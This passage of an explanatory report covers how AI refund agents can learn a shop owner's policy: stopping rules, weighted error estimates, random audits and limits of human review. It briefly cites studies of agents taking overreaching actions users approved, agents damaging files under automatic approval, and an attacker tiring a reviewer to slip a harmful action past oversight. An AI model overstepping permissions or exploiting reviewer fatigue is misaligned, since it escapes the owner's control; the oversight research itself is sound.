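| 1 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 112 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 80 |
| 3 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

The regret falls steadily and is measured in wrong decisions a month, a unit the owner understands, so an owner who can accept 100 a month could stop after two verdicts. The remaining gain does not show when the questioning is nearly finished.

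A regret limit has drawbacks too. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* notes that it doesn't bound the number of questions in advance, and that low regret on one set of options doesn't generally carry over to another. An owner who has found a good standard reply among 20 drafts may need to answer more questions when someone writes 20 new ones. The worst case also covers only the readings that fit the verdicts, so one wrong verdict can make the regret look smaller than it is. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) also allows questioning to stop for other reasons, such as when it becomes too burdensome.

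*BALD-SAM* (2026), a system that outlines objects in images with a person's help, combines three stopping rules. It stops when its total uncertainty is low, when no remaining question would add much information, or after 20 prompts. The refund agents need more than the first rule, because verdicts on lost parcels may never become predictable enough to meet it.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, tested a regret limit that allows for mistakes. Their method looks for the best of several options by asking how many times better one is than another. After each answer, it adds up the chances that each rival beats the current favourite by more than a tolerance:

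$$\Pr(\text{loss} > \varepsilon) \;\le\; \sum_{j \neq \text{favourite}} \Pr(\text{option } j \text{ is better by more than } \varepsilon)$$

The method stops asking when this sum is at most 10%, or when it reaches a cap on the number of questions. In simulations with 11 or 15 options and a 5% tolerance, this rule used 11–36% fewer questions than the cap allowed. Only 28–70% of runs met the 10% target before reaching the cap. Among those that did, the loss exceeded the tolerance at most 9.5% of the time, but this rose to over 17% when the method started with an overly optimistic assumption about errors and the answers were very noisy.

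The stopping rule had only a small advantage over a fixed budget with at least as many questions on average. It found the best option significantly more often in one of six scenarios, and the other five showed no significant difference. A fixed budget is therefore a reasonable choice for an owner who wants simplicity. Whichever rule the agents use, they should report whether they stopped because they had learned enough or because they ran out of questions.

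### Stopping confidently at a poor result

VISTA, the program that learned people's values from survey answers, stops when the best remaining question scores less than a set fraction of what that person's first question scored. Xu and colleagues compared it with computerised adaptive testing, a standard method for adapting a questionnaire to each person. The adaptive test places each person on a single scale and stops when the standard error of their position falls below 0.30. The percentages are again shares of the benefit of having all of a person's answers.

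| Survey | VISTA | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, 131 questions | 8.1 questions, 93.5% | 6.7 questions, 31.2% |
| PrimeX, 33 questions | about 8 questions, 62.5% | about 10 questions, 58.3% |

On the World Values Survey, the adaptive test placed each person precisely on its scale, but this was of little use because one scale can't represent separate views on religion, politics and immigration. The test reached only 42.2% with the best of five thresholds, and its results hardly improved with more questions, so no stopping rule could have made it work well. The comparison is therefore mostly evidence about the models behind the two rules. In plain accuracy, VISTA beat the best threshold by only 1.65 percentage points.

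On PrimeX, the adaptive test's standard error typically stayed above 0.6, so its stopping rule never took effect and it asked nearly all of the ten questions allowed. The difference between the two methods' results there could be due to chance.

The refund agents would make the same mistake if their readings differed only in overall generosity. After enough verdicts, they would be certain that an owner who forgives all lateness but insists on photos is moderately generous. They would then make wrong decisions about both late requests and requests without photos. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that collecting more data generally doesn't fix a wrong model, though it reduces the influence of a poor prior.

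All three learning-based rules share this weakness because they measure uncertainty only over the readings on the list. The agents that became 96% sure of the wrong policy after asking about six cheap items might well have stopped there, because by these rules they had little uncertainty left and little to gain from another question.

### Why the verdicts so far can't give an error rate

The share of the owner's verdicts that the agents predicted wrongly is a poor estimate of their overall error rate. It can be far too high, because the agents chose those cases for being hard to predict. It can also be too low, because they never asked about requests like the worn swimwear, where every reading is wrong.

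Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, correct for this by selecting cases at random but with unequal chances. If the agents show request $t$ with probability $p_t$, its verdict gets a weight of $1/p_t$. Over $T$ requests, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t \,\text{shown}} \frac{\ell_t}{p_t}$$

where $\ell_t$ is 1 if the policy got the request wrong and 0 otherwise.

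Suppose the agents show the owner each of the month's 200 doubtful requests with probability 1/5 and each of the 1,800 clear ones with probability 1/180. In this case they show 40 doubtful requests and 10 clear ones. The owner disagrees with the policy on eight of the doubtful requests and none of the clear ones. The unweighted disagreement rate is 8/50, or 16%. But each doubtful request shown represents five, so the weighted estimate is 8 × 5 / 2,000, or 2%.

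The correction makes the estimate right on average but unstable. If the owner had also disagreed on a single clear request, that verdict would have counted for 180 requests, and the estimate would have risen from 2% to 11%. Beygelzimer and colleagues' general guarantee may require up to $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many verdicts as ordinary random sampling, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest selection probability. When $p_{\min}$ is 1/180, that limit is 64,800 times as many.

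Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, give weights for agents that pick $M$ cases one at a time from a pool of $N$. If the agents had a chance $q_m$ of picking the $m$-th case from those left, its weight is

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

A case picked purely at random has a weight of 1. A case ten times as likely to be picked as under a random draw has a weight of about 0.1 if the pool is large. The weights remove the bias only if every case had some chance of being picked. Agents that always show the highest-scoring case break this condition, but they can meet it by picking at random one time in ten, for example.

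Even with good weights, the agents' policy will probably fit these verdicts better than it fits new ones, because the agents chose it for fitting these. Farquhar and colleagues' proofs don't cover this case, since they assume that the verdicts played no part in choosing the policy.

The remedy is to test the policy on new cases. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that audit medical records. It uses one set of cases to choose a rule for which of the agent's answers a clinician should review, freezes that rule, and tests the agent and the rule together on a separate set. Two systems with almost the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%, needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to meet the same reliability target. The refund agents should therefore freeze both the refund policy and their rule for passing requests to staff before anyone tests them.

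### What a random audit can prove

An audit sample is a set of cases drawn at random to measure how often the learned reading is wrong. If the policy's true error rate is $e$, the chance that it gets $n$ random cases all right is $(1-e)^n$. A clean audit supports an error rate below $e$ with 95% confidence when a policy that bad would pass at most 5% of the time:

$$(1-e)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e)} \approx \frac{3}{e}$$

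| Random cases, all correct | Error rate supported |
|---|---|
| 4 | below 53% |
| 20 | below 14% |
| 59 | below 5% |
| 299 | below 1% |

The four audit cases in the earlier plan for 20 verdicts could reveal a large blind spot, but they can't show that the policy is good. Each mistake the audit finds raises the number of cases needed to support an error rate below 5%, to 93 with one mistake and 124 with two. The owner should set the number of cases beforehand, because adding cases until the result looks good gives the policy several chances to pass.

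Seven error-free verdicts were enough to find the refund limit, assuming the owner has one. Without that assumption, it takes 299 random cases to confirm that the limit gives the wrong verdict on at most 1% of requests. *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, by Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, distinguishes between producing a rule with a low error rate and producing one together with a bound on its error that is both low and correct.

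Reaching a low error and proving that it is low usually take about the same number of verdicts when the cases are random, but the proof can take far more when the learner chooses the cases. For many problems, the true error then falls exponentially with the number of verdicts, while the best bound the learner can give shrinks only in proportion to one over that number. The proofs of these results assume that the owner never errs and that some candidate reading fits the owner's intent. The number of verdicts needed before the exponential fall begins can also depend on what the owner wants.

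### Who should draw the sample

The refund agents shouldn't draw their own audit sample, since they already choose the other cases. Even an honest agent that believes the question of worn swimwear is settled may leave those cases out as uninteresting, or group them with lamps and mugs.

A bookkeeper could draw the sample instead, or a short script that the agents can't change. Either one should pick random order numbers from the shop's payment records, not the agents' own log, after the policy is frozen. Requests that are awkward to judge have to stay in the sample.

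The owner should see the customer's original message and photos next to any summary the agents wrote, because a summary can omit the fact that matters. The agents' decision should stay hidden until the owner has answered. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view.

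Random samples catch few rare mistakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which 2% of items are defective. A random sample of 100 contains about two defective items, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Sampling equal numbers of routine, borderline and defective items solves this, but the results then need reweighting to represent the full set of items.

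Suppose the shop gets two requests a month that mention an injury. A random audit of 60 requests has a 94% chance of including neither of them. An overall error rate would also count a mistake about an injury the same as a mistake about a mug. The agents should send the owner every request that mentions an injury, and any refund above an amount the owner sets, before they act. The audit then covers the decisions the agents make alone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also suggests extra confirmation for agent actions that are hard to undo.

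### How much attention the owner has

If the owner approves requests without reading them, the audit measures nothing. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what might happen when a reviewer gets tired. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first $C$ reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%:

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big)$$

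where $\ell$ is the number of reviews so far. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is 60% reliable at the 45th review and hits the minimum at the 65th.

Turan ran this model on 125 coding-agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to classify. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. An attacker could also tire the reviewer with many harmless actions and hide a harmful one among them.

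Turan simulated reviewers rather than studying people, assumed that they get worse as they tire, and chose how quickly. The finding that too many reviews can do harm follows from those assumptions, so the numbers don't show how many refunds an owner can judge.

Studies of real users show that they have limited attention for overseeing agents. The 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work. Many skimmed the results, or checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to go without close monitoring. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners described giving up on reviewing information about their agents because of time pressure, fatigue or information overload. The paper warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit rather than trust.

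In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who decided on actions as they came up approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. In results from the first 94 participants, people who wrote a permission policy in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case.

How an agent asks for approval also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions had automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

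None of these studies measured how many refund verdicts an owner can give carefully. Sittings of 15 to 20 cases seem sensible to start with, and the agents can occasionally include an easy request to check that the owner is still reading. If the owner refuses a customer who returned the item promptly, sent a clear photo and has had no earlier refunds, the owner probably needs a break.

### A plan for 100 verdicts

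At half a minute each, 100 verdicts take 50 minutes, which the owner could spread over two or three weeks. More than half of the verdicts should go to the audit, because supporting a claim that the error rate is below 5% takes 59 random cases.

| Stage | Verdicts | Which cases |
|---|---|---|
| Varied cases | 12 | eight from the doubtful groups, four from different parts of the pool that looks settled |
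| Informative cases | 20 | those with the highest joint information gain, in batches of two or three |
| Repeats | 8 | six doubtful cases and two clear ones, a week later |
| Random audit | 60 | drawn by someone else after the policy is frozen |

The agents predict the verdicts on the varied cases and follow up on surprises, as in the plan for 20 verdicts. With the informative cases, they ask about lateness, missing photos and frequent refunds up to five times each, which takes about ten verdicts on average if the owner errs one time in ten. That leaves another ten for a refund limit or for exceptions found among the varied cases. If no remaining question is worth the owner's time, the agents should stop early and use the remaining verdicts for the audit. Ten more random cases would lower the upper bound on the error rate from 4.9% to 4.2% if the audit finds no errors.

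The repeats are meant to catch slips and changes of mind. When asked again, the same owner will contradict about one of the six doubtful verdicts. If several verdicts change in the same direction, the agents should go back to the owner before freezing anything.

The audit comes last, in three or four sittings. What it supports depends on how many of the 60 decisions the owner disagrees with.

| Disagreements | Error rate supported with 95% confidence | Wrong decisions in 2,000 requests |
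|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 4.9% | fewer than about 100 |
| 1 | below 7.7% | fewer than about 155 |
| 2 | below 10.2% | fewer than about 205 |

Even a perfect policy may disagree with the owner on some cases, because the owner makes mistakes too. Suppose the sample has 54 clear requests, on which the owner makes a mistake 1% of the time, and six doubtful ones, on which the owner makes a mistake 10% of the time. The chance of no disagreements is then 31%. The owner can look at each disagreement again a few days later, still without seeing the agents' decision. The agents should report the number of disagreements both before and after this second look, because rechecking only the disagreements can't reveal cases where the owner's mistake matched a wrong decision.

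The agents can't add the earlier 40 verdicts to the 60, even if they predicted every one correctly, because they chose those cases and learned from them. Once someone uses the audit to improve the policy, its cases can't measure the revised policy either. If the audit shows that the owner refuses worn swimwear, the agents should add that rule and then test the revised policy on new random cases.

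Even a clean audit provides little evidence about doubtful requests, which make up a tenth of the total. The sample would contain about six of them, and six correct decisions are evidence only that the error rate for that group is below 39%. If a policy got 30% of doubtful requests wrong and all others right, its overall error rate would be 3%, and the audit would still come back clean 16% of the time.

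The owner could instead draw 40 doubtful requests and 20 clear ones. If all 60 decisions were right, this would support an error rate below 7.2% for doubtful requests, but only below 12.5% for requests overall. A plain random sample is better for a first audit because the earlier stages concentrate on doubtful requests and hardly check the clear ones, where mistakes like the one about worn swimwear can go unnoticed.

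With 100 verdicts, no plan of this kind can show that the overall error rate is below 1%. That would take another 239 random cases after a clean audit of 60, all without a disagreement. At ten cases a month, this would take about two years, during which neither the policy nor the owner's wishes could change. Ten random cases a month are still worth asking for, because they can reveal new kinds of request and changes in what the owner wants.
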